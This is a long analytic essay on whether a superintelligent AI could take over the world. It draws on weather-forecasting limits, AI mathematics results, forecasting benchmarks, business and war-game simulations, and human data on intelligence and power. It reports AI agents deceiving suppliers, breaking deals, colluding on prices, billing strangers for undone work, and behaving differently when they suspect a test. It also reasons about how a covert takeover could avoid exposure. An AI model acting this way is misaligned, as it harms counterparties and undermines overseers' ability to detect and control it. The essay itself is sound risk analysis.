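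There is also a more basic reason why the 30-day hindcast is weak evidence that the atmosphere itself is predictable for a month. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AI weather models lack the fast error growth that is supposed to set the limit on prediction. Small disturbances grow slowly in these models, at a rate that doesn't depend on their size, whereas in physics-based models the smallest ones grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. The paper traced the difference to training data that leave out small, fast events. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances the forecast a day at a time was skilful for 9.3 days. The version that advances an hour at a time showed error growth closer to that of a physics-based model, and was skilful for only 2.0 days.

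But Hassanzadeh and colleagues also note that earlier researchers badly underestimated what was possible below the ceiling. One estimate held that forecasting the weather from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data, but AI models do it with about 40 years. A limit on one method of doing a task may not apply to another. The old estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day closely matching the present one, whereas neural networks learn how weather patterns develop and can account for the average effect of small events without tracking each one.

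So far, AI has given hurricane forecasters about one extra day of lead time. Google DeepMind's model makes three-day forecasts that are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, AFP reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026). An extra day is valuable to a town deciding whether to evacuate, but the gain is modest compared with what calculators brought to arithmetic.

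### Ball on experiments and hidden knowledge

Dean Ball, who writes a newsletter on AI policy, strongly suspects that people will build machines more intelligent than themselves within a decade, but he thinks such a machine would fail to take over the world. In his essay *2023* (2026), Ball defines intelligence as the ability to extract patterns from data, which is different from having the data. He doubts that a baby with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece, would grow up to invent all of modern science.

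Ball argues that there is no shortcut to predicting some processes. He imagines asking a superintelligence to predict exactly where the rivers, lakes and seas will be in fifty years on a dry planet with mountain ranges that is about to get rain. He claims that no calculation could produce the answer before the fifty years had passed. The scientist Stephen Wolfram calls this property *computational irreducibility*, meaning that the only way to find out where a process leads is to go through its steps.

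The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a computer may run the steps faster than nature does. Weather models calculate the next ten days in much less than ten days. Ball's claim is more plausible for an exact map, which would depend on the hardness of every rock and the path of every rainstorm. But planners rarely need an exact map. Rivers run along valley floors, so a geologist could say roughly where most would form. AI weather models similarly leave out individual thunderstorms and still predict the large weather patterns of the coming week.

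Ball's point about experiments is harder to answer. Scientists learn about cells and economies mostly by trying things, which takes time and money, and thinking can't fully replace this work. Ball therefore supports automated laboratories that could run thousands of experiments in parallel. More intelligence would also help scientists choose better experiments, but some results would still take time to appear.

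For example, Insilico Medicine used AI to find the drug rentosertib as a treatment for lung scarring. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), the company announced the start of a Phase 3 trial, the large test that usually comes before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. A more capable AI might have found a better molecule, but doctors would still have to wait to see how it affected patients' lungs. Part of the delay exists because regulators demand proof of safety. An AI system seeking power could ignore regulators, but it would still have to find out whether its inventions worked.

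Some of the knowledge that would be useful to an AI system isn't on the internet. Ball's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Taiwanese law forbids the company to publish some of its knowledge. Other knowledge exists only in the way its employees work together, so no single employee could write it down or sell it. Ball takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among its members.

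An AI system could sometimes get round this obstacle. TSMC's customers use its chips without knowing how to make them, and an AI system working inside the company might pick up much of what the employees know. But TSMC can refuse to sell to a customer, and its managers can restrict an AI system's access. Ball argues that such obstacles add up across the many steps of a takeover, and doesn't claim that any one of them would be enough.

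### Planning without prediction

Ball argues from limits on prediction to limits on what a superintelligence could achieve, as do Heninger and Johnson. The usual reply is that a good planner avoids plans that depend on predicting unpredictable events. An airline can't forecast the wind over the Atlantic a month ahead, so it loads spare fuel and lets its pilots change course. A superintelligence could likewise prefer plans that work under many conditions and correct them as events unfold.

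In its wiki's discussion of chaos in the brain, AI Impacts accepts that people might be controllable even if they are unpredictable. The controller would have to act on the same things that chaos amplifies, and do so faster than the *Lyapunov time*, the time an error takes to grow about 2.7-fold. If errors double every two days, the Lyapunov time is just under three days. A manipulator who talked to someone every morning could notice an unexpected reaction and adjust before it mattered, but would lose control if the person went on holiday without a phone.

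Chaos by itself doesn't protect anyone from a takeover, and many human conquerors have succeeded without precise forecasts. An AI system could cope with unpredictability by keeping resources in reserve and correcting its plans often, but both methods have drawbacks. A system that starts with few resources can't prepare for every possibility, and frequent corrections require constant contact, which gives defenders more chances to notice. Opponents can also make themselves harder to predict on purpose, as guards do when they vary their patrols at random.

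The reply also doesn't show how much better than people a machine would be at making such plans. If the best available plan is to keep reserves and react quickly, experienced people may already plan nearly as well as possible. For a similar reason, Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, whose argument AI Impacts summarises, think extra skill helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones.

### Mathematics

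None of these obstacles affects mathematics. Mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. A system can therefore try an enormous number of ideas and keep the ones that work.

AI systems are now better than people at solving open problems. A few years ago, as djbinder recalls in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), critics mocked leading models for being unable to multiply numbers reliably. In mid-2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which put them level with the world's best high-school students. As late as mid-August 2026, *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found only three problems on well-known lists, such as Hilbert's and Smale's, that people had solved with AI that year. By the start of December, AI systems, or people relying heavily on them,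 had solved dozens of open problems within a few months.

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), OpenAI announced results in October on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given its AI agents, and each solution took the equivalent of about three hours' reasoning by its public models. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, so most of the work involved more than searching for a single case that breaks a rule. OpenAI announced no progress on the other nine-tenths or so of the problems, which suggests that the agents still have plenty of room to improve.

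The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, had been unproven since 1859. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. The work took about six weeks, according to Business Today's *167 year old maths puzzle* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Dozens of people compiled it, several independent programs checked it, and the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he chose the line of attack and Claude then got far ahead of him.

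Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects the methods behind the proof to work for anything with a definite test, including AI research. If so, premise 1 holds well beyond mathematics. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026) places the sciences on a scale from deductive to inductive, and predicts that AI will have the least effect where scientists use experiments to choose between theories. AI has produced a run of major results in theoretical computer science, which is purely deductive, like mathematics. In physics, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity.

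### The field most like gaining power

Parts of a takeover would resemble mathematics. For example, someone looking for flaws in software can copy it, try thousands of attacks in private and see at once which ones work. But finding a flaw is easier than benefiting from it. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* points out that databases of flaws that attackers have exploited are growing much more slowly than databases of known flaws.

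Politics is more like hurricane forecasting, with the added difficulty that people react to predictions about themselves. But a politician, unlike a hurricane forecaster, can influence events.

Of the fields compared here, drug development probably resembles a takeover most closely. AI can produce ideas quickly, but the ideas then have to work in a complicated system that responds at its own pace, and other people can stop the project. The drug developer has the advantage of being able to test a drug on a few volunteers first, while a failed takeover attempt might warn everyone. The AI system's advantage is that it only has to do better than its opponents, who face the same uncertainty. A small lead might therefore let it win in an unpredictable field, even though it still could not foresee the future.

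It is very hard to know in advance how small a lead would be enough, or how far above human performance a machine could go in politics. Mathematicians could see room for improvement because they had lists of unsolved problems. Politics has no such list and no benchmark, although tests of how well AI systems forecast human affairs provide some evidence. Even in mathematics, people misjudged how soon machines would make those improvements. According to Yudkowsky, a week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

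## How good are AI systems at long-term strategy?

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), an essay by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, is the fullest statement of the view that extra skill helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones. They expect AI systems to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science, but doubt that the same systems would be much better than people at running companies or countries.

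Barak and Edelman separate short-term goals from long-term ones by how soon someone can judge the result. An engineer can test a bridge design before anyone builds it, but nobody can say with confidence whether a company's ten-year strategy is good until the company has tried it. A takeover is an extreme case of a long-term goal, since it might involve founding companies, winning political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories in secret. They therefore expect an AI engineer to have a large edge over a human one, and an AI chief executive to have a small edge or none, especially against people with their own AI tools.

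The division isn't strict. A reader of the essay replied that scientists make long-term plans too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined an approach to proving the Poincaré conjecture when it was far from obvious that the approach would work, and Grigori Perelman later turned it into a proof. A system that is very good at research may therefore have learned something about choosing a direction and sticking to it.

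### Prediction error and the horizon

Barak and Edelman draw prediction error as a curve that rises with the forecast horizon and then flattens. On the eve of an election, for example, anyone who reads the polls can give a good forecast of which party will win. A year earlier, a careful analyst will do better than someone guessing. Forty years earlier, neither can improve on the rule of thumb that each large party wins about half the time. Skill helps most between these extremes, in what the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock calls the Goldilocks zone.

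The curve is a sketch without numbers, so it doesn't show whether the flat part begins after a month or after ten years. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), which trains language models to forecast, accepts that social systems have such a ceiling but says nobody knows where it is. There is some evidence that skill moves it further into the future. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) argues that AI's advantage matters most where a forecaster has to combine many weak signals that affect one another, as in strategy.

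To show what superior strategy would involve, Barak and Edelman compare two ways of using AI to run a company. An "AI advisor" simulates the effects of a decision and explains them in terms the company's managers can check, for example that selling at a loss will raise market share. An "AI CEO" picks a strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the company follows it to the end. Such a strategy is like a queen sacrifice in chess that makes sense only after working through every possible reply. Barak and Edelman think that these plans would rarely work in the real world, and that few boards would follow one blindly.

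They admit that an AI might instead have better instincts than any human executive and no elaborate plan. In 2022 they saw no evidence for this in the successes of deep learning. This possibility matters more for a takeover than the queen sacrifice does, since few successful human leaders have worked from a plan with thousands of branches.

### Learning from distant rewards

Barak and Edelman also doubt that a system could easily learn long-term strategy. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries things and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to a reward. If the reward arrives only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end, the share of attempts that reach the reward is (1 − *p*)^*H*.

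Suppose each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end and the task takes 1,000 steps. Only about one attempt in 23,000 would reach the reward (0.99^1000), and the system would learn almost nothing from the others. With 100 steps, about 37% of attempts would reach it.

Programs that play games avoid the problem partly because they can return to an earlier position, whereas a company can't go back several months and try a different price. If a program could save its progress every 100 steps, it would need an average of 2.7 attempts at each stretch, or about 27 short attempts instead of 23,000 long ones.

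The result also depends heavily on *p*, the chance of a dead end at each step. If *p* falls from 1% to 0.1%, the share of 1,000-step attempts that succeed rises from 0.004% to 37%. A language model has already learned from human text what people usually do in a given situation, so it doesn't start by acting at random. Reinforcement learning then has enough successes to build on.

This is roughly what has happened since 2022, when Barak and Edelman wrote that reinforcement learning had had little success outside games and other simple settings. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar method in January 2025. DeepSeek rewarded a model for correct final answers and for following a required format, and its accuracy on a hard school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.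 Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train agents that write software and operate computers.

The general claim is out of date, but a narrower one still stands. A computer can check a proof or run a program's tests within minutes, and it can restart the task any number of times. Proving a theorem and writing a program are therefore short-term goals in Barak and Edelman's sense, however many steps they take.

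Forecasting is an intermediate case. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes how start-ups give an AI system a snapshot of old data, ask it about events that have since happened, and rerun the test with different instructions. Human forecasters can't repeat a test this way because they can't forget the answer. But old data record only what people did in response to what happened, so they don't show how a rival would have reacted to a threat that nobody made.

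### AI against expert forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a regularly updated set of questions about events that haven't happened yet. Some questions come from data series such as share prices and counts of armed conflicts. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and often concern one-off events. The institute compares forecasts using the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

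In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best model's score at 0.101 and the superforecasters' at 0.081 (lower is better), and projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026, earlier than projected, that several systems could no longer be distinguished from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which depend more on judgement.

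Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024. The institute has to estimate how those forecasters would have done on newer questions, and it concedes that the estimate grows less reliable with time.

Dominus (2026) raises a different problem in *The Copier Line*. Forecasters on ForecastBench see the current market price when they answer a market question, so a system can score well by copying it. After Dominus corrected for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026 beat the price they were given, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) also reports that its system matched superforecasters but was less accurate than the consensus in busy prediction markets. These results support Barak and Edelman's view, because they suggest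 that the best individual forecasters, human or AI, have little room to outperform a well-informed crowd. However, the crowd's forecasts aren't necessarily as accurate as forecasts could be.

Tournaments avoid the outdated baseline. In early 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus set a team of its best bots against ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots scored 1.25 points below the professionals, a difference small enough to be luck. In the second quarter of 2025, they had scored about 20 points below. Individually, though, nine of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with hundreds of entrants. The cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best, and it covers only four months.

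None of these questions requires the forecaster to act. A strategist has to know how a rival's response would depend on her own choices, such as whether to raise her price or move her troops. Scott Alexander discusses such conditional questions in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. When the institute tested AI systems on them about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts he interviewed believed the systems were still behind top superforecasters, but wouldn't guess whether the systems were better than an average clever person.

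The institute now plans to use Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. This would test an ability much closer to strategy than predicting the price of oil is, though still without a human opponent. Multi-year forecasts will take longer to test because researchers must wait years for the outcomes.

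### AI in business

Business is a better test of strategy, because customers and suppliers respond to what the system does. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has a model run a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500. The model finds suppliers, bargains by email, sets prices and deals with refunds. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and others go out of business. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times as much (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*).

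The record has been rising by about $822 a month. At that rate, a model would reach the human figure of $63,000 in just under five years, but this projection is unreliable because AI progress can be uneven. In forecasting, AI went from clearly behind humans to level with them in a year. The human figure is also an estimate of what a good strategy could earn, not the result of people playing the same simulation.

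Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol won three of four games in which the three models ran vending machines at the same location. All three models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, for example, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in an earlier contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. So the models will bluff and break deals without anyone telling them how. But they did this to other programs, and a real supplier could take legal action over a lost shipment.

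A simulation can also mislead when a model recognises it. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details of the Vending-Bench paper and suspected that its suppliers and customers were part of a test. It placed small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came 12th. Its low rank may reflect suspicion more than poor business sense, and other models' high ranks may partly reflect how well they guessed the designers' rules.

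The Princeton researchers Chen, Narasimhan and Liu built *CEO-Bench* (2026) to test longer chains of decisions. A model runs a fictional software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, decides how much to spend on advertising and research, and negotiates with large clients. It has to infer customer satisfaction from cancellations and complaints. Spending reduces the company's cash immediately, while the benefits may take weeks to appear. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that most models went bankrupt and that a simple fixed rule with no AI beat nearly all of them.

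Most of the models did no better than a rule of thumb, which resembles the flat part of Barak and Edelman's curve. But a few models beat the rule, and on the flat part nothing should. Most of the others failed because they were bad at the task, a problem later models may not have.

AI systems have struggled to run real shops. Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office, where it lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let employees talk it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). A second phase went better, but Anthropic had changed the model, the instructions, the tools and the staffing at the same time, as IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes, so nobody knows which change helped. Journalists tested a similar kiosk at the Wall Street Journal's offices in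 December 2025. It ordered a PlayStation 5, wine and a live fish, and went broke, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. These customers were only mildly adversarial, and they got the better of the AI by talking to it.

Newer models have dealt less badly with strangers, but they haven't made money. In September 2026, Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* gave each of seven models $300 and a computer for 72 hours. None of them earned anything. One billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and another was inactive for over 40 hours straight.

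Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December, is the most recent test. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each founded five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the businesses made 12 sales in all and lost a combined $2,742. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent little. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly printed funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, but spent more on advertising than it earned. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with a typical 4% for businesses run by people.

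Three days is far too short to judge a business strategy. Plenty of good companies lose money in their first week, and Andon didn't run a comparison with 15 human founders given the same money and deadline. The result is evidence that today's models can't reliably make quick money from strangers, which an AI system that began with no resources would need to do. Andon's shop in San Francisco may eventually provide more evidence about whether an AI system can run a business patiently. Andon signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the Claude-based agent that runs the shop $100,000, enough to cover the rent for about 13 months.

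### Diplomacy and war games

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight over a map of Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their written moves simultaneously, and they can break their promises. In 2022 researchers at Meta described Cicero, which combined a language model with a program that predicted the other players' moves and used those predictions to choose Cicero's moves. Cicero played 40 online games against 82 people. It scored more than twice the average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

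In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen further games and found that Cicero consistently outplayed people mainly because of its moves, and that it had difficulty deceiving and persuading them.

Opponents in Diplomacy adapt within a game and remember betrayals, but the map is fixed, all the legal moves are known, and the game ends the same day. The people who played against Cicero in Meta's experiment didn't know that one player was a program, so they had no reason to search for its weaknesses as researchers later did with the Go program KataGo. Cicero also didn't have to hide its armies, since every player can see every piece.

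*Human vs. Machine* (Max Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts with those of language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts and models broadly agreed but differed on particular actions, and the models' tendency to favor violence varied from one model to another. Agreement with experts doesn't show that the models' strategy was good, because nobody knows which choices would have worked.

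In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models reasoned about what the other side believed, announced plans they didn't intend to follow and judged how credible their threats were. Models used nuclear weapons in almost every game. No model gave way, even when it was losing badly, and threats made the opponent escalate more often than comply.

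The bluffing shows that the models can reason about an opponent who is reasoning about them. The outcomes are less impressive, since they included nuclear war. A simulated leader loses nothing by escalating. A simulated crisis also takes only an afternoon, while a real one may depend on a secret that takes years to come out.

### What METR's time horizons measure

People who expect AI systems to carry out long plans often cite the research group METR. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues timed skilled people on about 170 tasks and gave the same tasks to models. They fitted a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people needed. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which its curve crosses 50%. The best model in early 2025 had a horizon of about an hour, and the horizon of the best models had doubled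 roughly every seven months since 2019. In early 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at more than ten hours, with a very wide margin of error because few of METR's tasks take people that long.

This trend is remarkable, but METR's "horizon" has almost nothing to do with Barak and Edelman's. METR measures how much human work a task contains, while Barak and Edelman mean how long the consequences take to arrive. Rewriting a program may take a person ten hours, but tests will show at once whether it works, whereas an ultimatum that takes two minutes to send may have consequences that take ten years to arrive.

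Most of METR's tasks involve programming, machine learning or computer security. They have automatic scoring and no opponent who changes tactics. METR also found that models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those where the situation changes or a mistake can't be undone. A 50% success rate is also low for a plan with many stages. A system with a ten-hour horizon would get through ten independent ten-hour stages in a row about 0.1% of the time, although it could do much better if it noticed its mistakes and tried again.

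### Can small advantages add up?

A strategist who makes slightly better decisions than her rivals every day doesn't have to see ten years ahead. Suppose two sides compete over many equal, unrelated decisions, and one side has a 51% chance of winning each. Its chance of winning the majority is 58% after about 100 decisions, 74% after about 1,000, and 98% after about 10,000. Casinos make their money this way. Each decision can be a short-term one with a quick result, which is where Barak and Edelman expect AI to be strongest, so their own argument supports this reply.

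Prediction markets offer some evidence that AI systems are good at long-term strategy. A developer at the forecasting start-up Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on the Kalshi market in seven months. The gain, nearly sixteen doublings, came from many bets that each paid off quickly. It was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and with enough people betting, some will get extraordinary returns by luck. FutureSearch, whose AI came fifth in the Metaculus Cup, had made 6% on its $100,000 since June. Returns from an edge in small markets also stop compounding once the bets are large enough to move the price.

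Speed may replace some foresight too. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen writes that AI judgement is generally worse than human judgement, but an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The forecaster now thinks judgement matters less than he once believed, because people often rely on it when they don't have time to look things up.

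The businesses give less support to this view. A Vending-Bench model writes 60 to 100 million tokens over its simulated year, far more than any shopkeeper could, yet earns about a quarter of what Andon estimates a good human strategy would. Bottleneck's models spent most of their 72 hours idle, and thinking faster would not have brought them a customer. Speed helped the forecasters because they needed more research, whereas the shops lacked buyers and good judgement, and their errors compounded.

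Compounding also requires being able to lose a round and keep playing. Someone who loses a bet on Kalshi can place another tomorrow, but a conspirator who makes one bad mistake may lose everything. The dead-end calculation then applies to carrying out the plan as well as to learning it. If each of 1,000 secret steps has a 1% chance of exposing the plan, the plan has a 0.004% chance of staying hidden. To have a 90% chance, the system would have to keep the risk at each step to about one in 9,500. Adding steps makes exposure more likely, even though adding bets makes a small edge in a market more reliable.

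Running many copies in parallel doesn't remove the difficulty. With 23,000 independent attempts at the 1,000-step plan, the chance that at least one would stay hidden to the end is about 63%, but thousands of others would fail first and alert people. An AI system could do better by using fewer steps, or by working openly and so having less to hide. Ordinary commerce and politics would suit working openly, and the gradual version of the takeover argument depends on that approach.

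## Does greater intelligence bring greater power in human history?

Tests of AI strategy cover days or months, but people of very different intelligence have competed for power for thousands of years. If intelligence easily brought power, the people who run governments and companies should be far more intelligent than everyone else.

Sweden has unusually good data on this question. For decades almost every Swedish man took a cognitive test at 18 or 19, when he enlisted for military service. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Becomes a Politician?*, matched the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 to the jobs they later held. The test measures problem solving and verbal, numerical, spatial and technical understanding. The army reports scores from 1 to 9, with the middle fifth of men scoring 5 and the top 4% scoring 9. Psychologists also interviewed the men who scored at least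 5 and rated their leadership potential from 1 to 9, based on traits such as social maturity and emotional stability.

The average man scores 5.1 for cognitive ability and 5.3 for leadership. These are the averages for selected occupations in 2011:

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802 |
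| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 | 676 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640 |

Sweden's leaders are more intelligent than average, but not by much. Mayors are about 0.6 standard deviations above the average, so a man with their average score would score higher than a little under three-quarters of other men. A man with the doctors' average would score higher than almost nine in ten.

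Barak and Edelman use these figures to support their view that intelligence matters less in jobs with long-term goals. Chief executives of large companies earn three times as much as doctors despite scoring lower. Part of the difference in scores comes from how people are selected, since medical schools choose applicants largely on grades and tests, while voters and company boards look for other things. The averages also don't show whether the cleverest mayors are the most effective ones.

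Other results in the same study suggest that ability does help people gain office. The average cognitive score rises with rank, from 5.5 for unsuccessful council candidates to 5.9 for councillors, 6.2 for mayors and 6.4 for members of parliament. Family background explains little of this. When Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their brothers, the gap in cognitive scores was still 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the whole population.

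Grace describes the politicians' scores as a slightly shifted curve, and a slight shift in the average can make a large difference at the top. Suppose that scores follow a bell curve among both politicians and the public, with the same spread, and that members of parliament score 0.7 standard deviations higher on average. Someone *z* standard deviations above the public average is then e^(0.7*z*) times as likely to be in parliament as someone with an average score. At two standard deviations, that is about four times as likely. However, Sweden has only 349 seats for about seven and a half million adults, so even a person with that score has a chance of roughly one in 7,000.

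### Income and wealth

Grace also cites an estimate that Americans with an IQ of 130 earn between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than those with an IQ of 100. The same range appears in Ohio State University's *You Don't Have To Be Smart To Be Rich, Study Finds* (2007), which describes Jay Zagorsky's research on 7,403 people surveyed in 2004. The published paper, *Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007), puts the gain at $234 to $616 per IQ point, or about $7,000 to $18,500 for 30 points. Zagorsky held other factors constant. If these included anything that intelligence improves, such as education, the estimate leaves out part of the effect of intelligence.

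Macmillan's textbook figure *Smart and rich?* gives the correlation between test scores and income in Zagorsky's data as 0.30. This means that 9% of the variation in income (0.30 squared) is associated with differences in test scores.

Zagorsky found no clear relationship between intelligence and wealth, but suspects that clever people save less of what they earn. The finding seems to weaken the takeover argument more than the weak link between intelligence and income does, because an AI system seeking power would have to accumulate resources. However, such a system would presumably not spend its income as people do. Human data on success reflect what people want as well as what they can get, and most clever people aren't trying to become as powerful as possible. This also applies to Grace's observation that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

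Researchers disagree about whether ability keeps rising with pay at the top of the income scale. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found that among 59,000 Swedish men, average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in income. According to Fortune (2023), the researchers think extreme success owes more to family resources or luck than to ability.

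Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, made the same comparison for Finnish conscripts and found no plateau. The link between ability and pay became stronger near the top, and 29% of the highest-earning 1% had scored in the top band of the cognitive test. Terviö and two colleagues then found a similar pattern in Norway, where almost none of the top earners had the lowest scores, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024). In 2023 Terviö could not explain why Finland differed from Sweden.

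These comparisons all measure how clever rich people are, but for the takeover argument it is more useful to measure how much clever people gain. When Terviö analysed his data this way, he found that earnings rose with ability across the whole range of scores, and somewhat faster at the top.

### Can anyone extend the line beyond people?

A weak relationship between intelligence and power among people doesn't rule out a large effect for a much more capable mind. In an invented example, each standard deviation of ability adds 0.3 standard deviations of success. Someone two standard deviations above average in ability would gain 0.6, an advantage that bad luck could easily cancel. An AI system 20 standard deviations above average would gain six if the relationship stayed linear. On a bell curve, only about one person in a billion is that far above average, so the system would rank with the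 eight or so most successful people alive.

How much power this represents depends on what a standard deviation of success is worth. If each standard deviation multiplied a person's wealth by five, six of them would turn $100,000 into about $1.6 billion. A system with that much wealth would still be far from ruling the world.

The human data can't show whether the relationship stays linear at higher levels of ability. The top band of the Swedish test contains everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above average, so men two and four standard deviations above average both score 9. IQ also ranks people against one another, and the highest rank among eight billion people corresponds to a little over six standard deviations above average. Nobody could score 20 standard deviations above average, so the example needs a different scale of ability, and no existing scale clearly extends from people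 to machines.

Power might grow more slowly at higher levels of intelligence, because someone who already understands a problem gains little from understanding it faster. It might also grow more quickly, if a slightly better mind could invent something that no other mind could. As a small example, Terviö cites a study of Finnish men in which about 7% of those with the top score in visual and spatial reasoning had become inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

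One reply to this evidence is that people are too similar for their differences to reveal much. Grace doubts this because the human range is wide in at least some skills. Chess programs, for example, reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997. Progress was much faster in mathematics, where AI systems took less than a year and a half to go from the level of the best high-school students to solving dozens of open research problems. If other abilities follow mathematics, the human data cover a narrow range and are a poor guide to what lies beyond it.

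### Authority and trust

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argued in 2026 that people who worry about superintelligence misunderstand where power comes from. He reasoned that if intelligence means the ability to achieve one's goals, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin would be among the most intelligent people alive, and Stalin might have been the most intelligent person in history, while if it means skill with abstract ideas, physicists should be running the world. Patel thinks powerful people have the authority and trust to make many others cooperate with them. By his account, Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and that government gives its president a great deal of authority.

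A president who leaves office is just as intelligent as before but far less powerful, which supports Patel. But authority doesn't explain how people obtain it. Stalin defeated rivals with much better reputations as thinkers, largely because he controlled Communist Party appointments and filled posts with people who depended on him. This also took ability, though not the kind an IQ test measures.

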